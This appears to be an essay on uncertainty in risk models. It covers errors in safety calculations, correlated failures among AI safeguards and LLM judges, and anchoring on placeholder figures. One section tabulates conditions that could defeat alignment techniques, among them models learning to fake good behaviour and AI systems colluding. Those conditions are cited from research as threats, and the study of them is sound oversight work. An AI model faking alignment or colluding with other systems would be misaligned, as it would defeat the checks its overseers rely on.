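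Bates cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread, and recommended that funders try to find out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. But the survey doesn't measure this. One respondent might answer 50% because the outcome depends on luck that nobody can predict. Another might answer 50% because the problem is either easy or nearly hopeless, and they can't tell which. Only the second thinks the world could be either high-risk or low-risk, but both give the same answer. The spread of Bates's products shows how much 42 people disagree, which is a poor guide to how the risk varies between possible worlds.

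A funder who has to act now would mostly need the mean, even with a perfect distribution. In the example of a 0.1% or 50% risk, a safety measure that halves the risk lowers it by 12.5 percentage points on average. A funder who used the 3% figure would expect a reduction of 1.5 points and might refuse to pay for the measure. The rest of the distribution matters when the funder can learn more before acting, or has a different plan for each case.

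### When the calculation itself is wrong

The ranges so far allow for errors in the inputs but assume that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider what happens if it isn't. A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is correct. The overall probability has a second part:

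P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. Then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the original calculation more precise, or replacing its inputs with distributions, would hardly change the result.

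A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is too low an estimate for most papers. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though such mistakes can kill. Physicists also make large mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

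Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists calculated that the risk that it would produce "strange matter" that would consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

The safety case did have a flaw. It relied partly on natural collisions in space not having destroyed the Earth. But nobody would be around to notice if they had, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the safety case's conclusion held despite the flaw.

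*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, had spoken of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes. The overall probability can be that low only if the chance that the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is wrong, is also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no human argument is that reliable.

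Allowing for mistakes nearly always raises an estimate of one in a billion, because the true probability can be lower by at most one in a billion but higher by far more. An estimate of 10% could just as easily be too high as too low, and the correction is usually negligible.

Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument helps a great deal, so their reasoning need not forbid everything just because no calculation is certain. If each of two independent arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The Large Hadron Collider analysis had three arguments. The first was that any black holes the collider made should evaporate. The second was that if they didn't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. The third was that even if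 both of these arguments are wrong, dense stars have survived the same kind of collision.

The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of the risk if the calculation is flawed. The example uses one in a thousand as a placeholder, and Ord and colleagues admit that for the collider nobody has much idea what the value should be. It could be much lower, since a flaw in the safety calculation doesn't make the collider dangerous. If it were one in a million, the overall risk would be only 2 in a billion, twice the report's figure. The argument shows that a calculation alone can't justify extreme confidence, but it can't supply a better number.

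The Delegation Risk Framework gives its research assistant a 0.0001 chance of deploying malicious code, which would cost $1 million, so this risk adds $100 a month to the expected harm. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind the 0.0001 is badly wrong and the true figure is 5%, the risk adds about $600 instead. The assistant's total then rises from $1,770 to about $2,270, over its $2,000 budget. In a model of this kind, tiny probabilities attached to huge losses need the most suspicion, because a small doubt about them can outweigh everything else.

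### Do guessed ranges add information?

Whether guessed ranges are more informative than guessed points depends on what the modeller wants from them.

Ranges help show which guess matters most. Suppose the analyst in the six-factor example knows one factor only to within a factor of 10 and the other five to within a factor of 3. The most uncertain factor then accounts for 47% of the variance. Measuring it exactly would narrow the range of the product from a factor of 29 to a factor of 12, while measuring one of the others would narrow it only to a factor of 24. The widths are guesses, but this ranking holds as long as the analyst is right about which factor is the most uncertain.

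Using ranges instead of point estimates can also expose false certainty, as it did for the Drake equation. Nobody needed to know precisely how wide the ranges should be, because using a point estimate amounts to assuming the number is known exactly, and almost any reasonable range made an empty galaxy plausible.

The mean is much less trustworthy because it is very sensitive to the widths of the ranges. If the analyst widens all six ranges from a factor of 3 to a factor of 5, the median stays at one in a million, but the mean rises from 3.8 to about 18 times the median. Few people could say whether their uncertainty about an unprecedented event is a factor of 3 or 5.

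The 90% label on such a range is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the truth will fall inside nine times out of ten, which nobody has checked, and ignores shared errors and mistakes in the model. A modeller with only guesses would do better to run the calculation with several error ranges, and with both independent and correlated errors, and publish all the results. The guesses are good enough for the decision if every run leads to the same choice. But if widening the error range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 5 changes the choice, then the decision depends on the width of that range, which nobody knows.

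## How much rests on assuming that failures are independent?

An analyst's guesses can all be wrong in the same direction, and the failures they describe can also happen together. Suppose a company has three safeguards that check an AI system's work, and each misses 10% of problems. A problem gets through only if all three miss it. If they fail independently, the probability of that is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

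so 0.1% of problems get through. The company can measure the 10% by testing each safeguard separately. But separate tests can't establish the 0.1%, because they don't show whether the safeguards miss the same problems.

With no assumption about dependence, the joint miss rate could be anything from 0 to 10%. Imagine 1,000 problems, of which each safeguard misses 100. If all three miss the same 100, two of the safeguards are useless and 10% of problems get through. If the third catches everything that gets past the other two, none do. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For n safeguards with miss rates q₁ to qₙ, they are

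max(0, q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all miss) ≤ the smallest q

The share of problems that get past every safeguard can't be higher than the miss rate of the best one. The lower limit is zero unless the safeguards catch so few problems that some must get past all of them. For example, if three safeguards each miss 80% of problems, they catch at most 60% between them, so at least 40% get past all three.

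When failures tend to coincide, assuming independence understates the risk that several backups fail at once but overstates the risk that a chain of necessary steps fails. For example, if a task has three necessary steps that each fail 10% of the time, independence gives a 27% chance that at least one fails (1 − 0.9³). If the steps tend to fail together, the chance is lower, and it can be as low as 10%.

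### The beta factor

Engineers often describe the overlap between backups with a single number, the beta factor (β). This is the share of each component's failures that come from a common cause that disables all of them. If the remaining failures are independent, the probability that three safeguards with a miss rate of q all miss a problem is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)³

With a common-cause share of 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107, or about 1.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

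| Common-cause share | All three miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1× |
| 1% | 0.2% | 2× |
| 10% | 1.1% | 11× |
| 50% | 5.0% | 50× |
| 80% | 8.0% | 80× |
| 100% | 10% | 100× |

Even a 1% share of common failures (β) doubles the result. Rasmussen's team used 1% for the upper bound in their control-rod calculation. Few people could say from experience whether two AI systems share 1% or 10% of their failures, so β is often a placeholder too.

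Two pages of the Delegation Risk Framework correct the same estimate differently. *Common Mistakes* warns against multiplying the miss rates of three 90% verifiers, and suggests that together they might catch only 92% of problems. *Entanglements* has the same three layers catching 95%, and calls the 50-fold increase in risk over the independent estimate an "entanglement tax". By the formula above, the first figure implies a common-cause share of about 80% and the second about 50%. The warning is right, but neither page gives a source for its figure, so a team that copies either one is still relying on a guess.

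### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers similarly hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately and a computer took the majority answer, a mistake in one version wouldn't matter. Engineers had already used pairs of separately written programs to control the flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals in Sweden. Calculations of how much safer this made a system assumed that the versions failed independently.

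Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and weren't allowed to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

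Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right output more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

The students had made the same mistakes without copying each other, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all appeared at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways they can. About half of all the faults appeared in more than one program.

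One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, and this alone is enough to break independence. Suppose a fifth of problems are hard, and each of the three safeguards misses half of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each still misses 10% overall. Even if they work quite separately on every hard problem, all three miss

0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.025

This is 2.5% of problems, 25 times as many as if failures were independent, even though the safeguards share nothing except the problems they face. So keeping teams, companies or models separate doesn't guarantee that their failures will be independent.

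The experiment was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that supporters of the method had misrepresented their work. They had concluded that the result might not extend to other programs, and that using several versions might still work, though less well than the theory predicted.

A statistical test can reject independence, as theirs did, but can't easily confirm it when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. To be 95% confident that a joint failure rate is below 0.1%, a company needs about 3,000 tests without a joint failure, and for a rate below one in a billion, it needs about 3 billion.

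Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Of these, 27 made no mistakes on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical error. To find the smallest circle around three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

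### Two copies of one model

In a coding experiment, the versions at least come from different authors. A company that uses AI to check AI may instead run two copies of the same model, one to do the work and one to review it. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often such pairs fail together.

Bhardwaj and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, then ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. The missions were shop and banking tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a watchlist, and ordinary code scored the results. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran the same model on 6,000 missions, a different model from the same vendor on another 6,000, and a model from a different vendor on the rest.

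When both agents ran Mistral Small, at least one of them failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90%. The first agent failed on 39% of all missions and the second on 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but they both failed on 36.3%.

Part of this could come from the handoff, because bad work from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But in a separate experiment, two copies of the model did the same task without seeing each other's work, and the overlap was still 83–85%. So most of it seems to come from weaknesses the copies share.

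The table shows what happened when the second agent ran a different model. The overlap is the share of missions where both agents failed, out of those where at least one failed. The odds ratio is the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed, divided by its odds of failing when the first has succeeded. The last column applies that ratio to two safeguards that each miss 10% of problems. This is an extrapolation, since the agents in the experiment failed far more than 10% of the time.

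| Second agent | Overlap | Odds ratio | Both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90% | 784 | 9.0% |
| Different model, same vendor | 74% | 131 | 7.7% |
| Different model, different vendor | 79% | 107 | 7.5% |
| Independent agent | – | 1 | 1.0% |

Using a different model made the two agents' failures less dependent, but still far from independent. Choosing that model from a different vendor brought no clear further improvement, because the difference between 131 and 107 is within sampling error. Overlap alone is a misleading measure here because the same vendor's substitute was a weaker model that often failed alone. Each such failure lowers the overlap without making the two agents more independent, so the different vendor looks worse by comparison.

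This is strong evidence against using a second copy of a model as an independent check. The evidence on vendors is much weaker, since Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one substitute of each kind and the substitutes also differed in ability. All the models in the main experiment were small, and they failed on more than a third of missions. A smaller test used a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, as the first agent. It failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions, but the second agent also failed on all 33. Some of those failures probably spread from the first agent to the second through the handoff.

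### When more data makes the estimate worse

An analyst who knows that failures aren't independent might measure how often each safeguard fails and how often each pair fails together, then fit a statistical model of the dependence. A common choice is the Gaussian copula, which in its simplest version assumes that one hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the task, affects every safeguard. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the confidence bound from such a model can become less reliable as the data grow.

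Knowing how often each pair of safeguards fails together doesn't determine how often all three do. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of problems, and each pair jointly misses 5%. All three might miss the same 5%, or there might be no problem that all three miss. Both cases fit the measurements. A fitted model gives one value between 0 and 5%, but where that value falls in the range depends on the form of the model, not on the data.

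Bhardwaj and colleagues construct a case with three components, where each works 60% of the time and any two both work 46.5% of the time. Under the Gaussian model, the probability that all three work is 39.2%. But another pattern of failures with the same figures for single components and pairs gives 33.0%. If that pattern is the true one, the model overstates the probability by 6.2 percentage points.

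The rest of the proof is about how two quantities change:

1. The analyst wants a cautious figure, so they report a lower confidence bound, which is the model's estimate minus a margin for sampling error.
2. With n missions, that margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.
3. The 6.2-point gap doesn't shrink, because it comes from the model's shape.
4. Once the margin is smaller than the gap, the "cautious" bound is usually above the truth, and the probability that it is below the truth tends to zero as n grows.

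They checked this by simulation, with 200 repetitions at each sample size. A bound that should have been below the true value 95% of the time was below it 36% of the time with 250 missions and 1% with 2,000. When the simulated failures followed the Gaussian model, the bound worked as it should.

One alternative to assuming independence is a certificate that assumes no particular form of dependence. The analyst runs the components on the same missions, records how often each one works and how often pairs and larger groups all work, and calculates a confidence interval for each rate. A computer then searches every pattern of failures consistent with these intervals and reports the worst one. In a test of four copies of a model on 717 missions, all four worked 53% of the time. The certificate guaranteed only 25% using the figures for single copies and pairs. Adding the figures for groups of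 three raised the guarantee to 41%.

The certificate is valid only for similar missions and the same versions of the models. It also becomes impractical for large systems, because the number of patterns doubles with each added component. If all the components have already run together, it is simpler to count the joint failures directly. For example, if the company with three safeguards ran all of them on 1,000 known problems and 12 got through, it would measure a miss rate of 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 2.1%, without having to estimate β.

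Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar gap in real data. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%. Since there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is higher than the prediction. (A mistake in the answer key would make all the models look wrong at once, so some of the excess may not be their fault.)

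### Do different language models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, which covered more models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

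Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. This is roughly consistent with the small, uncertain effect of vendor in the two-agent experiment. Pairs of more accurate models also made the same mistakes more often, even when the two models came from different companies. So as AI improves, each safeguard may get better, but the safeguards may also be more likely to make the same mistakes.

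Shared errors also matter when one model grades another, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking marks the wrong answer as right. In tests by Kim and colleagues, graders consistently overrated models that were less accurate than themselves.

In a panel of graders, such mistakes can be expressed as lost votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the first implies the second. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about as much as

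k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2. More judges would hardly help, because with this correlation the result can never exceed 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would have predicted fewer than one.

However, Kohli counted a judge as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the 51 may have been reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. Even so, other tests also suggest that judges' errors are not independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that its ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and reports that switching model family or prompt style doesn't remove the shared errors.

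The same problem affects modellers who ask several language models to stand in for experts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. If three language models give similar probabilities for a placeholder, their agreement is weak evidence that the number is right.

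A company could look for models that work differently rather than models from different vendors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts, to identify pairs that fail more independently on other tasks. This comparison could help a company choose which models to combine, but the company would still have to measure how often they fail together on its own work.

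### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

AI companies also use several safeguards to make their models behave well in the first place. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether these would fail under the same conditions. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

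Dung and Mai compare seven techniques. Three train a model on feedback from people, another AI system, or a weaker supervisor ("weak-to-strong" training). In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering changes the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the results.

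For each technique, Dung and Mai judge whether seven conditions could defeat it:

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | No | No | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
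| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour doesn't carry over from training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

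The three feedback techniques, which are the easiest to add to today's models, have nearly the same weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training fail in exactly the same conditions, so combining them adds no coverage. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last condition could defeat both. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on whether developers can combine these two. They also argue that a less reliable technique can be more useful if it fails in different conditions. If one safeguard misses 10% of problems, adding a second that also misses 10% but shares 80% of the first one's failures leaves 8% undetected. Adding an independent safeguard that misses 30% leaves only 3%.

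The table lists possible common causes of failure but doesn't estimate how often they occur. "Yes" means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, and two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and some entries are doubtful. For example, they write that amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they mark it as safe from both in the table. Their argument is a good reason not to multiply the failure probabilities of alignment techniques, but it doesn't provide a number to use instead.

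### How much partly dependent safeguards still help

Dependence makes extra safeguards less useful than the multiplication suggests, but seldom useless. With a common-cause share of 10%, three safeguards let 1.1% of problems through, compared with 10% for one. That is about 90% of the improvement they would bring if failures were independent. With a share of 50%, three safeguards still let through half as many problems as one, and with 80%, a fifth fewer.

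The coding experiment gives some support to this reply. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs and took the majority answer, which cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. If failures had been independent, as the multiplication assumes, groups of three would have averaged only about 0.3 failures per million, several hundred times fewer than they did.

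*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve models and 224 programming problems. Majority voting achieved less than half of the gain expected if failures were independent, and no group of models beat the best single model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that combining models can't correct a mistake in the specification they all work from, and recommends remeasuring the correlation between failures whenever a model changes.

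A vote is a harder test than a set of safeguards, however, because most of the voters have to be right, whereas one safeguard can stop a problem that all the others miss. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was wrong 15.7% of the time and the best single model was wrong 9.5%, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of questions. A company that stops work whenever any checker objects can benefit from that lower figure, but it also gets more false alarms. If three independent checkers each wrongly stop 5% of good work, together they stop 14%.

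How much the assumption matters depends on the decision. Suppose the company faces 1,000 problems a year, and each one that gets through costs $1,000. A single safeguard leaves an expected loss of $100,000. Two more would reduce it to $1,000 if failures were independent, or to about $10,700 with a common-cause share of 10%. If the two extra safeguards cost $50,000 a year, they are worth buying either way. But if the company will only go ahead when the expected loss is below $5,000, assuming independence would wrongly lead it to go ahead.

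The assumption also affects what the company should do next. With a common-cause share of 10%, a fourth safeguard of the same kind would save only about $660 a year, because it would miss the problems that the other three all miss. Halving the common-cause share would save about $4,900, so the company would do better to find out which problems all three miss and fix the cause.

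## Do illustrative figures anchor the people who see them?

Gooen gives the research assistant a 5% chance of deploying buggy code and calls figures like this illustrative. A team that adopts the model should replace the 5% with its own estimate. But people who have just seen a number tend to give estimates closer to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If the team would have said 10% but says 8% because it saw the 5%, the placeholder still affects the result.

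### The wheel of fortune

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. The participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

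One way to measure the pull is to divide the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36

A result of 0 would mean people ignored the number, and a result of 1 would mean their estimates moved as much as the number did.

The effect can be stronger. In 1995, Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman asked Berkeley students to estimate 15 quantities, including the length of the Mississippi. Students who first considered whether it was longer or shorter than 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles, and those who considered 2,000 miles gave 1,500. The gap between the medians was 0.62 of the gap between the anchors. Students who saw no number gave a median of 800. Anchoring does harm only to the extent that the anchor is wrong, and here the high anchor improved the estimates because the river is about 2,300 miles long.

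Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated four of these questions with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Anchoring was one of ten effects, out of thirteen, that replicated consistently. But the researchers told people whether the true value was above or below the anchor instead of asking them, so the anchor carried some real information. The essay *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* compares the raw figures and finds a smaller gap in the replication than in the original study on every question.

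*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a statistical summary of the whole literature, combines 2,601 results. The average effect is 0.83 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who saw a high number gave a higher estimate than about 80% of the people who saw a low one. The effect remains large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results. The results also vary far more than chance can explain, so the average doesn't reliably predict the effect in any one case.

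### Why a number pulls

Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number, move away from it, and stop too soon. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, looked for this one-way movement and found no evidence of it. But *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which reports experiments with 1,968 people, concludes that adjustment, or noise in people's answers, fits its results better than the rival theories.

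One rival explanation is selective accessibility. Someone who considers whether the bug rate could be 5% looks for reasons why it might be, and still has those reasons in mind when giving their own estimate. Another is scale distortion, in which the number changes how people use the scale but not what they believe. A manager might think all along that bugs are "fairly unlikely", but write 4% after seeing 5% and 1% after seeing 0.5%.

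People may also treat the number as information. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* argues that this is sensible, since someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below 40 million usually has a reason for choosing that number. Gooen presumably didn't pick 5% at random either, so a reader who knows nothing about bug rates could reasonably move their estimate a little towards it.

It matters which theory is right because changed beliefs would affect a person's decisions, while a distorted scale may not. Some evidence for scale distortion comes from mock trials. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, describes research in which people awarded more damages when the plaintiff demanded more, but did not think the plaintiff had suffered more harm.

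### Which numbers pull hardest

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports that anchoring is weaker or absent when the number is random, measures something different from the answer, or merely happens to be nearby. In the metastudy, anchoring was weaker when the number was less informative about the answer or when people felt they knew more about the subject.

The evidence conflicts on how an anchor's plausibility changes its effect. More extreme anchors had larger effects in the metastudy, but in the legal experiments that Bystranowski and colleagues combined, moderate anchors tended to have the largest effects. Some legal researchers have found that an absurdly high demand backfires by making the plaintiff less credible, while others have found that it still works.

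A placeholder in a risk model has most of the features of a strong anchor. It is a probability, usually a reasonable-looking one, shown to someone who is about to estimate the same probability and often has little idea of the true value. The only feature that works against anchoring is the label marking the number as a placeholder.

### Judges, estate agents and forecasters

Anchors can also influence experts in their own field. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an experiment with trial judges who averaged more than 15 years of experience. The judges read about a crime and considered a sentence demanded by a computer science student in the role of prosecutor. Those given a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those given a demand of 12 months. This is a pull of about 0.36, the same as for the wheel of fortune.

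Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of legal decisions, covering 2,177 legal professionals and law students and 6,372 laypeople. Giving participants a number shifted their decisions by 0.58 standard deviations compared with giving them none, and giving a high number rather than a low one shifted them by 0.91. Correcting for publication bias reduced these effects to 0.40 and 0.62. The table gives the uncorrected effects by type of participant and type of number.

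| Condition | Number compared with none | High number compared with low |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Number from one side in the case | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Irrelevant number | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| One number | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| A competing number as well | 0.40 | 1.18 |

Professionals anchored 11–23% less than laypeople, and irrelevant numbers anchored people 9–33% less than numbers from a party to the case. These differences could all be due to chance. A competing number, such as a defendant's counteroffer, reduced the anchoring effect by more than a third in one kind of study but was associated with a larger effect in the other, so adding a second placeholder isn't a reliable way to offset the first.

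In the 1980s, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found anchoring among estate agents too. Agents who toured a house valued it more highly when they were given a higher listing price. Part of this effect may be reasonable, because an asking price is some evidence of what a house is worth.

There is much less evidence on forecasters. A reader of *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* recalls a workshop at which about a dozen people estimated the probability of an event. Half of them had a large number in the corner of their sheet, where a page number would go, and half had a small one. The average estimate was about ten times as high in the group with the large number. With so few people, one or two high answers could produce a gap like that. A large replication of an earlier experiment with incidental numbers also found no effect.

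### Numbers that people know to be random

The legal experiments suggest that people anchor even on numbers they know to be meaningless, in which case labelling a figure as a placeholder won't do much to prevent it. According to Bystranowski and colleagues, participants in experiments by Birte Englich and others moved towards a prosecutor's demand even when they knew it was randomly generated. The samples were small, though, with 39 to 52 people in each of the experiments that Englich's group published in 2006.

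Experiments on prices are less consistent. In 2003, Dan Ariely and two colleagues asked 55 business students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for products such as a cordless keyboard or a bottle of wine. The students then gave the most they would pay, and those with higher digits offered much more. A Swedish replication found the same effect. Two other teams set the first price by rolling dice in front of participants, and neither found an effect. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes a replication study that lists further failures, including a field experiment with peanuts and sports cards.

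*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of prices and found a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than in the early studies and larger when the anchor wasn't random.

The dice were perhaps more obviously meaningless than a social security number, but that probably doesn't explain the different results, because Tversky and Kahneman's wheel looked as random as the dice and still influenced people's answers. Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson asked participants in a similar experiment whether they thought the number was informative. About a third said it was, yet their answers were only about a quarter as strongly related to the number as everyone else's. Nobody has a good explanation for these mixed results.

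A number labelled "illustrative" is less obviously meaningless than a dice roll, because the label suggests that somebody chose the number to look realistic. The failures to anchor people with dice rolls are therefore only weak evidence that the label will protect readers.

### Do warnings help?

An "illustrative" label is also a warning not to trust the number. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) ran three replications with 657 people in total and found no evidence that warning people about anchoring reduced it (*Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*).

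Some other attempts to reduce anchoring did better. Both *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and the metastudy report smaller effects when researchers used debiasing techniques. These include warnings, but another common technique is to ask people for reasons why the number might be wrong. In the metastudy, rewarding accuracy and putting a page break between the number and the question both made little difference.

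A warning also helps only the people who see it, and most readers of the first reactor study saw only its Executive Summary. Someone who copies the research assistant's $1,770 figure into a presentation can easily leave out the word "illustrative".

### Estimates of human extinction

For unfamiliar risks, the way a question is asked can change people's answers far more than any of the effects above. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI by that date.

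In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

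The first answer about AI is 600,000 times as high as the second. If a modeller multiplied each by 8 billion people, the expected death toll would be 160 million with the first and about 270 with the second.

The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so either could have caused the drop. Percentages may draw people towards the range from 1 to 99, while examples of very rare events may draw them towards tiny numbers. A further survey could separate these effects by showing the same examples as percentages. The result shows only that most respondents had no stable estimate to report, not which answer is closer to the truth.

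The follow-up didn't include the tournament's superforecasters or AI experts, whose median estimates for extinction from AI were 0.38% and 3%. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected them to be less sensitive to the format because most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their estimates by a factor of several hundred. The tournament also showed participants earlier expert estimates, where these existed, before asking for their own, which may have anchored some of their answers.

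According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but they give an unlikely event far too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it. The institute planned to look for better ways to ask about such events.

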